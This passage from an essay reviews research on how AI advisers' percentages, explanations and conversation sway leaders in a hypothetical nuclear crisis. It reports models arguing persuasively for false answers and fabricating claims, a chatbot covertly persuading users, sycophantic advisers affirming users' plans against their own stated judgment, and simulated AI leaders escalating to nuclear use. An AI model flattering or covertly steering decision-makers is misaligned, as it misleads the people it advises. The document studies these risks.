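People who saw percentages were generally more cautious than people who saw words, whereas an illusion of rigour should have made them bolder. Online participants' support for action was 0.45 points lower on average with percentages. At one of the colleges, 199 officials read only the hostage story. Their average support for action was 4.52 with percentages and 5.33 with words, and their support for waiting was nearly a point higher with percentages. The 208 officials at the other college read all three stories, and their overall support for action hardly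 changed. The evidence that percentages made officials more cautious therefore comes mostly from the hostage story. Percentages did not make people significantly more willing to act in any of the samples.

Friedman and colleagues leave open whether this was careful thought or a dislike of numbers. The hostage story suggests one possibility. Analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were at a certain compound, and "very likely" that soldiers could bring them out alive if they were there. If the estimates are given as 65% and 80%, a reader can multiply them to get a 52% chance that the raid succeeds. The words can't be combined this way, and a reader who wants the raid to go ahead can interpret both phrases generously.

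Producing numbers had a worse effect than reading them. In another experiment, participants judged how likely 35 statements about world affairs were to be true, some using percentages and others a set of seven phrases. The officials who used percentages gave judgments further from 50% (by 26 points on average, against 19) and were less accurate. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the people who were worst at the task. Among the better half, the difference was not statistically significant.

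The caution that Friedman and colleagues found is consistent with the hotel experiment. Chang and colleagues put an attribute with a number next to one without, and the number drew attention away from the other attribute. In the hostage story, every probability a reader saw was in the same form, so no number could draw attention away from a word. The percentages made the chance of failure easier to see. Both effects could occur in the same meeting, where a figure of 67% might make a leader more careful about the blockade but less likely to consider the ambassador's cable.

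The main Vietnam indicators could lead officials to set aside a judgement like the ambassador's, but they could not prompt this caution because none of them gave the probability that the strategy would fail. Such a probability might have made some officials more cautious, although if Gelb and Betts are right, presidents heard gloomy forecasts and escalated anyway.

A larger study weakens the case that percentages are especially bad for the people who write them. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were badly overconfident whether they used percentages or words. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

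These were quick answers to survey questions, so they measure officials' intuitions and not the work of an intelligence staff. Still, statements to which officials gave a 10% chance turned out to be true 32% of the time. In the invented crisis, the leader who put the chance of attack at 10% may have been just as overconfident. If so, the AI's 67% deserves more weight than the leader would like to give it. The ambassador's belief that the adversary is bluffing may be overconfident too. Qualitative dissent is worth hearing, but the dissenter's experience does not guarantee that it is well calibrated.

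### Scoring a phrase afterwards

The Brier score is the usual way to check forecasts. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. If an attack follows the 67% forecast, the score is (1 − 0.67)², or about 0.11. If no attack comes, it is 0.67², or about 0.45. Lower is better, and the average over many forecasts shows how good the forecaster is. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, and the average official in Friedman's 2025 study did worse, scoring 0.280. Reading for two minutes about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274.

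The Brier score of a phrase such as "an attack is likely" depends on who converts the phrase into a number. When Friedman and colleagues compared officials who used percentages with officials who used phrases in 2017, they tried several conversions. The percentage group's scores were 14% worse under one conversion and 6% worse under another. A forecaster has even more freedom, and can claim after a quiet week that "likely" meant barely more than 50%. Psychologists call this elastic redefinition, and it is one reason why analysts may prefer vague words.

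Language models may also attach different probabilities to words than their readers do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5, to give a probability for each of eleven expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but they tended to assign higher numbers, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance". The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. People also disagree about this word, and their answers cluster near 0% and near 50%. If a model describes a missile strike as "possible" when it puts the chance at 50%, some ministers will conclude that they needn't worry.

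That test used words in isolation, and a real assessment would supply context. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested the reverse task. It gave nine models sets of simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer, and asked for the best verbal description. The models usually picked the same phrase when they saw the same data again, but a stronger phrase did not reliably mean a higher probability. They were even worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was. Giving them the summary statistics directly did not solve the problem. Most of these models were small, and GPT-5.4 was the only large commercial one, so the results may not apply to a system that a government would buy.

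In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a model trained to report its confidence as a number performed about as well as versions trained to use phrases. A government that wants to check its AI adviser's record therefore has a good reason to ask for percentages, even though they may draw attention away from anything that isn't quantified.

### Longer explanations and surer readers

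Removing the numbers from an assessment would not remove its authority, because prose can also persuade. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 Americans to estimate the chance that a language model's answers to test and trivia questions were correct. Most participants did not know enough to check the answers, and a leader reading about troop movements on another continent is in the same position.

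In the part of the study that varied the wording, the model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For one set of questions, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34. Readers were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and most confident in those with a long one. The extra words did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a reader rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. That chance was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to mean much.

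Words about certainty had a strong and more useful effect. "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence considerably. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability of being right, readers' confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely, and they became better at spotting wrong answers. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, have long been superseded. The finding about readers may still hold, though people have had more practice with chatbots since then.

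An explanation's argument may matter as much as its length. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. When shown only the answer, participants accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones. An explanation arguing that the answer was correct raised these figures to 75% and about 58%. When the explanation gave arguments on both sides, participants accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. This was the only kind of explanation that made people reject more of the wrong answers.

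Each group had only 25 people, so each of those percentages rests on about 100 judgements, and differences of five or ten points could easily be chance. If the result holds up, making the model argue against its own conclusion may be an easy way to improve AI crisis assessments. The assessment would then include objections, but they would come from the model, and a leader who had read them might see less need to ask the ambassador for others.

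### A percentage inside a persuasive paragraph

Real assessments would probably combine a number with fluent prose, as the invented one does with its 67%. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this, but the number accompanied a bare answer, not a paragraph. Participants answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and stated how likely they were to be right. They then saw a model's answer, in some cases with the model's stated confidence, and could revise.

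Seeing the model's answer made people 5.6 to 7 percentage points more accurate, but also more overconfident. At the start they overestimated their accuracy by about 4 points. The answer alone added 4.2 points to this overestimate, and the answer with the model's confidence added 7.6, without a significant further gain in accuracy. Among people who had been unsure, the answer alone added 7.0 points and the answer with the model's confidence added 14.1. People who were already fairly sure hardly changed. If leaders behave similarly, an AI's percentage will influence undecided leaders most.

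Part of the trouble was that the five models Sun and colleagues tested overestimated their own accuracy by between 20 and 60 points, so people who trusted the stated confidence took on some of the error. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers did better when the expressed certainty matched the model's chance of being right. Whether a percentage helps or harms therefore depends largely on its calibration. Few leaders could judge in a crisis how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it proves right.

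The evidence on whether the surrounding prose adds anything is mixed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI. They were about a quarter of a point more confident on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. It made no difference to their confidence whether the AI explained its verdict, its uncertainty or nothing. This fits poorly with the effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found, though the tasks differed. Perhaps the safest reading is that stated certainty influences people fairly reliably and explanations only sometimes do.

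Verbal hedges can influence readers as much as percentages do, and they go wrong in the same way. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), adding hedges to only the wrong answers cut people's acceptance of those answers from 59% to 34% and barely changed their acceptance of right answers. When the AI placed its own hedges, 69% of the answers it hedged were wrong, but acceptance of the right answers it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%.

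Quantification fixation could also occur within a single paragraph. The invented assessment gives a number for the risk of attack if the blockade holds, but not for the risk of looking weak by easing it. If leaders behave like the people choosing hotels, they will lean towards easing the blockade simply because the other risk has no number. If the model had instead put a number on the danger of concessions, say a 40% chance that they would invite new demands, leaders might lean the other way. Either way, they would be taking Yankelovich's third step, treating what is hard to measure as unimportant, even though the report appears to cover everything.

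The paragraph may also change before it reaches the leader. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 AI relays. Each call to Gemini 3.0 Flash received the previous version and had to share the important parts. A short news story began with 26 pieces of information and ended with about nine. Names, places and sums of money tended to survive, while percentages, quotations and hedges tended to disappear. Very confident and very tentative texts converged on the same moderate confidence. When a text contained competing arguments, the strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones disappeared. Human readers rated the relayed texts as more credible and more polished than the originals, although they remembered fewer of the facts.

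No crisis briefing would be summarized 100 times, and nobody told the model to preserve probabilities or minority views. But most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and Shanahan expects AI to enter nuclear decision-making through this sort of staff work, where each document draws on the last. A leader at the end of a much shorter chain could still receive a polished paragraph about an expected attack, without the 67% needed to score it later or the analyst's remark that the launchers might be a bluff.

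## Experiments on questioning an AI adviser

In most of the experiments on numbers and prose, people read advice they could not reply to. Officials who received the hamlet scores were in much the same position, since the computer gave no reasons for a grade. A leader who reads that there is a 67% chance of attack can ask a language model what the figure is based on, what would lower it and whether the launcher movements might be a bluff.

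One hope is that questioning the model will expose claims that rest on weak evidence. For example, if an aide asks why the model concludes that the crews are resting before an operation, and the reply mentions only the fall in sorties, the aide can tell the leader that the claim is a guess.

A language model can produce a fluent, relevant reply to almost any question, whether or not the reply is well founded. On the worrying view, each reply raises the leader's trust and may also make the leader feel that the assessment has passed a test. A careful leader who asks ten questions could therefore end up more confident in a wrong answer than one who asks none.

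The two views differ over what happens when the AI is wrong. An experiment that tests them has to count separately how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

### Asking for reasons

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing the verdict of an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the verdict. A second also had a dashboard that explained it, showing for example which facts about the applicant counted most and what change would have reversed the verdict. A third got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot by choosing questions from a menu. A fourth used a version of that chatbot that also compared the AI's reasoning with the three factors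 the participant had named as most important. The fifth could type any question to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which called up the explanations and rephrased them.

| What participants could use | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
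| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chatbot, using the participant's own factors | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people give up more of their own correct answers. Only the basic scripted chatbot made them significantly better at accepting good advice. The people who could question GPT-4 freely were the worst at resisting bad advice, and significantly worse than those with the dashboard. They also understood least about which facts had driven the AI's verdicts, even though they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the group that saw only the verdict. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something after hearing it explained.

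Deferring to this AI was reasonable, since anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 70%, better than any of the groups. On the hopeful view, questions should help people pick out the AI's errors, but they did not do so here, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

The study's percentages are rough because each person disagreed with the AI only a few times. GPT-4 is also an old model, and it was explaining the verdicts of a separate program, whereas a model used in a crisis would be explaining its own judgement. Its stated reasons might not be its real ones.

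Two experiments on written AI explanations had different results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People who saw a language model's explanation were 72.5% accurate, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They also recovered from wrong AI answers more often than any other group, though still less than half the time. But in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations increased reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones. The explanations also made decision times longer and less predictable.

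A likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question includes everything needed to check an answer, so readers can spot a bad argument. Crisis assessments are more like the loan cases in this respect, because the text can't show what an adversary intends, just as it can't show whether a borrower will repay.

### Arguing with the adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that are the closest successor to the loan study. Participants answered two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed some of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, right or wrong, and allowed it to make things up.

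The third experiment, with 420 students, ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI argued for the wrong answer in a conversation with some students, while others saw only a single line presenting the wrong answer as correct. The conversation persuaded 42% of the students who had it, and the line persuaded 17% of those who saw it. In this case, conversation more than doubled the influence of bad advice compared with a verdict without reasons, which is a fair stand-in for a hamlet grade.

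Earlier questions in the same experiment support the hopeful view. Among students who never learned whether their answers were right, the AI won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. The corresponding figures for the one-line hints were 25% and 32%. Conversation therefore increased acceptance of true answers far more than of false ones.

If the adviser is right in half of its disagreements with a person, then on these figures the person would end up with the right answer about two-thirds of the time after a conversation and less than half the time after a hint. Conversation gives better results than a hint unless the adviser is right in fewer than about 22% of disagreements. However, this comparison was exploratory and covers only questions on which the students felt sure of themselves.

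The benefit disappeared when students were unsure. The first two experiments each ended with a question on which the student had little confidence. In the first, the AI won 76% of these arguments when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. The second also found no advantage to being right. Conversation seems to help people who already know enough to notice a bad argument. In the invented crisis, the ambassador would probably question the model more effectively than the leader would, and a government that had stopped employing people like the ambassador would lose its best questioners as well as its dissenters.

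People can also judge an adviser by its record, if they know it. When students found out after each question whether they had been right, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of them of the final falsehood, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right (48% against 38%). A leader who has asked a model about an adversary's intentions for six days may also lack this feedback, because nothing has yet happened to show which answers were right.

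The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants acting as advisers. The AI won people over 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers. The humans did worst when they had to argue for a false answer after choosing the true one themselves. They won only 26% of those arguments on the final question, whereas the AI won 63% of all its arguments for false answers. The human figure comes from few conversations, but it suggests that people who doubt what they are saying often fail to hide it. The officer who defended a low count of enemy forces without believing it might have given himself away to a persistent questioner, but a model's prose may contain no such sign.

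These models tried to persuade, which an honest crisis adviser would not do. The experiments show that conversation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but they give little evidence of how often an ordinary adviser would argue so hard for one.

### Persuasion on political questions

The largest experiments on conversation with AI concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults and 19 models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions 41% more than a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, conversation moved opinions 52% more.

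Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared newer models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The conversations were about British policy and typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After about eight hours with it, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

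The AI's advantage came from how much text it produced. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their views. The accuracy of the claims mattered much less. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims.

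This suggests limiting the length of an AI adviser's replies so that an ambassador can keep up, but that may not be enough. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories and found that an AI that wrote half as much was about as persuasive. The effect weakened when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. People do respond to evidence, which is good only if the evidence is accurate.

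The 2025 experiments checked more than 466,000 claims to test whether persuasive models are less accurate. The most persuasive instruction, to argue with facts and evidence, lowered accuracy. Under it, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Having a second model pick the replies most likely to persuade also lowered accuracy, by about two points. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

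The false claims themselves did not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Errors seem to be a by-product of packing a conversation with claims. Greater persuasiveness also did not always come with lower accuracy. Among models that had all received the same training for conversation, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. A leader therefore cannot conclude that a persuasive adviser is unreliable, and certainly not that it is reliable.

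All these people had agreed to a conversation with someone who would try to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in a study of 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their opinions moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation.

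A leader in a crisis raises the subject without being forced to and gives it full attention, which looks more like the single conversation than the eight-week experiment. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment is closer to the hidden influence through staff papers that Shanahan expects. A one-point change over eight weeks is mildly reassuring about that kind of influence, but officials read staff papers to form a view, and the participants already had one.

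### What political opinions can tell us about officials

A question such as whether to raise a tax has no agreed answer, so these experiments can measure how much the AI influenced people but not whether that influence was justified. Changing an opinion in a survey also has no consequences for the participant. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour too, but an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated.

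Talking to an AI raised charitable donations in one experiment with real money but had no significant effect in another. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a professional fundraiser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ significantly between the groups, so trust in an adviser does not always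 change what people do. The first AI was instructed to raise money, while the second gave advice, as a crisis adviser would.

Officials also know more than the average participant. Knowledge helped a little in the debating study, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Officials have colleagues they know, whereas the debaters were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. An ambassador who has briefed the leader in person for years might be more persuasive than a world champion debater typing to a stranger.

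The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The fading matters for elections, but it doesn't protect a leader who has to decide the same afternoon.

### When the model moves towards the questioner

An AI adviser can persuade its questioner, but a sycophantic one also shifts its answers towards the questioner's view. Researchers often measure sycophancy by asking a question with a known answer and then objecting to the reply. *FIGS* (2026) describes a widely used test, SycEval, that objects with a plain contradiction, a claim to expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation, in increasing order of strength. A change from a right answer to a wrong one is called regressive, and a change from wrong to right progressive. *FIGS* criticises the test for counting both as sycophancy, since a model should give way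 to a valid objection.

The measured rates vary widely. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which asking "are you sure?" reversed an average of 46% of answers across ten models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small models with objections that contained no argument, and found rates of 0.8%, 10.7% and 38.6%. A government would not choose any of these models today.

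More recent experiments have tested when giving way does harm. In *Not One Belief* (2026), empty challenges made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to repair wrong ones. On that evidence, a leader who challenges every answer without giving a reason will make the adviser worse. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the result of a challenge depends on how much the model can write before it replies. When it had to be brief, caving in and correcting itself went together. When it could reason at length, it corrected itself more than it caved in. A hurried leader who demands one-line replies may therefore get the worse behaviour.

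An AI has more room to flatter people when it gives advice than when it answers questions with a known answer. Maier and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The AI never openly challenged anyone's plan, and the humans did so 3% of the time. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the £97, it gave the whole sum to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, which was roughly what its users already had in mind and almost the same as the human advisers' £36. People noticed that the AI was agreeable but still trusted it more, and the more agreeable they found an adviser, the less manipulative they thought it was.

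The weight *w*, the measure of unearned authority used so far, does not capture this. Suppose the leader mentions the 10% estimate before asking, and the model replies that about 10% sounds right. The leader's estimate has not changed, and *w* cannot be calculated because the two estimates are the same. Yet the leader is now more confident because of an answer that may only repeat what the leader said.

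The officers who inflated reports in Vietnam also told people what they wanted to hear, but they mostly skewed the reports in one direction, to please their superiors. Everybody up the chain received the same false number, which an outsider such as Sam Adams could compare with other figures. An AI adjusts its answers to each questioner separately. A defence minister who expects an attack and a foreign minister who suspects a bluff could question the same model, and each could arrive at the cabinet meeting believing that it had independently confirmed their view, when it had only repeated it.

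A model's slant toward the questioner's view is in one respect easier to detect than an inflated body count, because anyone can ask the model the same question again without revealing a view and compare the answers. Schwarzkopf's battalion could not refight its battle for a superior who did not care about the number. Maier and colleagues found the gap between £97 and £37 in roughly this way. The ministers could do the same by exchanging transcripts, though they might not think to.

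### Questions that help

Asking an AI adviser for sources that somebody can check is the best-supported request. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. Junk sources and broken links would presumably not help, according to the study, and models have sometimes invented references. Participants also treated inconsistencies in an explanation as a sign of unreliability. Since a model can give different answers to the same question, an aide could ask twice and compare the answers.

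Asking for the strongest contrary case has weaker support. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that presenting a case for and against a claim has shown promise and may reduce over-reliance but not remove it. This fits the small experiment by Palod and colleagues on explanations that argue both sides. The request has to be for the opposing case itself, since the loan study found no significant benefit from a chatbot that only compared the AI's reasoning with the participant's own factors.

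Having the AI ask some of the questions may also help. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about a model's answer help them spot flawed claims. Before giving its own view, a model could ask the leader what the launchers would be doing if the adversary were bluffing.

The evidence on sycophancy suggests that it would also help to ask the model before stating an opinion and to support objections with facts, though nobody has tested these habits on leaders. If the ambassador reports that these brigades leave their garrisons every spring, the model has a legitimate reason to change its answer, which it doesn't have if the ambassador only asks "are you sure?"

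*Is That Clear?* summarises work in which both sources and explanations made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. In the invented assessment, the claim that three brigades left their garrisons could come with a satellite picture, which an aide could check in minutes, but no picture could show that the crews are resting before an operation. A leader who has seen the first claim confirmed may not think to ask about the second, even though the interpretation of a fall in sorties as a sign of attack depends on it.

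## Tests of how much authority AI assessments earn

A leader who cannot check a claim, such as the one about the resting crews, can still ask how often the model's earlier claims were right and weigh the assessment accordingly. Researchers now have good measurements of AI accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions. For the judgements an AI crisis assessment would contain, their evidence comes mostly from simulations and the opening days of one real war.

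### Forecasts with a score

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular tournament in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots give probabilities for the same questions. In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A lead that small could easily be chance. The lead had been 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

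When the answer to a question turns out to be yes, Metaculus scores the bots against the professionals as

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bots put the chance of an attack at 67% and the professionals put it at 60%. If the attack comes, the bots gain 11 points. If it doesn't, the score compares the chances they gave to peace, 33% and 40%, and the bots lose 19. A lead of 20 points is like giving 50% to something that happens when the other side gave it 41%. A lead of 0.26 is like 50% against 49.9%.

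The bots were also faster. In the spring tournament they had an hour and a half to answer each question, while the professionals had three days and could discuss it with one another.

A second benchmark, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A forecaster who gave 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not would score 68.9, while one who always answered 50% would score 50. A score of 68.9 is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.10, where lower is better.

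If an AI's errors are about as large as the leader's and independent of them, the warranted weight on its forecast, *w*, is 0.5. Few leaders forecast as well as the professionals on Metaculus. The officials in Friedman's 2025 study would have scored better by answering 50% every time, and a leader who forecasts no better than they did should move more than halfway towards a good AI forecast on an ordinary question.

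The superforecasters' figures date from 2024, when they answered a different set of questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It has an obvious interest in doing so, but its *Not So Fast* also points out that Metaculus asks only short-term questions, which matters more for a crisis.

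### What the record leaves out

Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions ended in no. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells them to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That approach wins points over hundreds of questions. It may even be sound in a nuclear crisis, since none has yet ended in nuclear war, but we can't learn much from so few cases about how close any of them came.

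Suppose a leader wants to know whether a model's 67% forecasts are better than a coin toss. If they are well calibrated, about two in three will come true, and if they are worthless, perhaps half will. It takes about 35 such forecasts with known outcomes to distinguish these two cases with reasonable confidence. A bot that answers hundreds of questions a season can build that record fairly quickly, but there will not be 35 nuclear crises on which to test a model.

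The 67% in the invented assessment is also a conditional forecast, since it applies only "if the blockade holds". Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess whether they were better or worse than an average smart person.

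The claim that easing the blockade would lower the risk is harder still to test, because it is about cause and effect. If governments mostly ease blockades when the other side has already begun to back down, easing will look more effective than it is. The institute is trying to test causal forecasts with a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows, which they can't do with a real standoff.

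Forecasters, human and AI, also do badly when a field stops behaving as it used to. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best of them gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one within months.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) is the nearest thing to a forecasting test in a live crisis. It tested several models on 42 questions across 11 moments from the first days of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, giving them only news published before each moment. The war began after the models' training ended, so they could not have memorised what happened. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signalling among several governments.

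On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, the models judged that an American attack was close. But when Li and colleagues asked separately whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks and treated the military build-up as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diplomacy a much lower probability. An aide who asked only the second question might have told the leader there was still time. Li and colleagues do not treat their questions as a proper benchmark, partly because an event that had not happened after a week might still happen later.

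Without recent news, models can do far worse. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested how well two older models could forecast escalation in conflict zones using only their training data. In seven countries that get little news coverage, Llama 3.3 predicted escalation every time and was right in about a quarter of cases. In the four best-covered countries, GPT-4o predicted none of the escalations that occurred. Either model could have written a confident analysis to support its forecasts.

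Even an excellent forecasting record would not show whether AI assessments crowd out human deliberation. Harford argues that forecasting is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together. A government that gets its probabilities from a model can have better forecasts while its ministers understand the situation less well.

### Models as players in a nuclear crisis

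Real nuclear crises are rare, so researchers simulate them. Payne (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

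Accounts of the results differ on what a figure of 95% measures. In Payne's paper, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, not the share in which anyone used a nuclear weapon. The models still often used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military forces in the disputed area. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

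| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

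GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in games with no time limit (17%) but used them in every game with a deadline. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios.

Payne's simulation shows what models can do as players. They had instructions to act as heads of state, some with an assigned temperament such as "unpredictable", in a contest that one side would win. Advising a leader is a different task, and the leader can refuse the advice. The evidence also comes from only 21 games.

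The models' forecasts before each move are closer to an AI crisis assessment, and Payne could score them. In games without a deadline they were fairly accurate, although GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its opponents showed. The worst errors came when a deadline arrived. In one game Gemini forecast an all-out conventional mobilisation because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly bluffed, but GPT-5.2 launched an expanded nuclear campaign. Gemini had read the earlier turns correctly, but they were a poor guide to the last one. A model that has studied six quiet days of a standoff could make the same mistake.

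### Models asked to recommend a course of action

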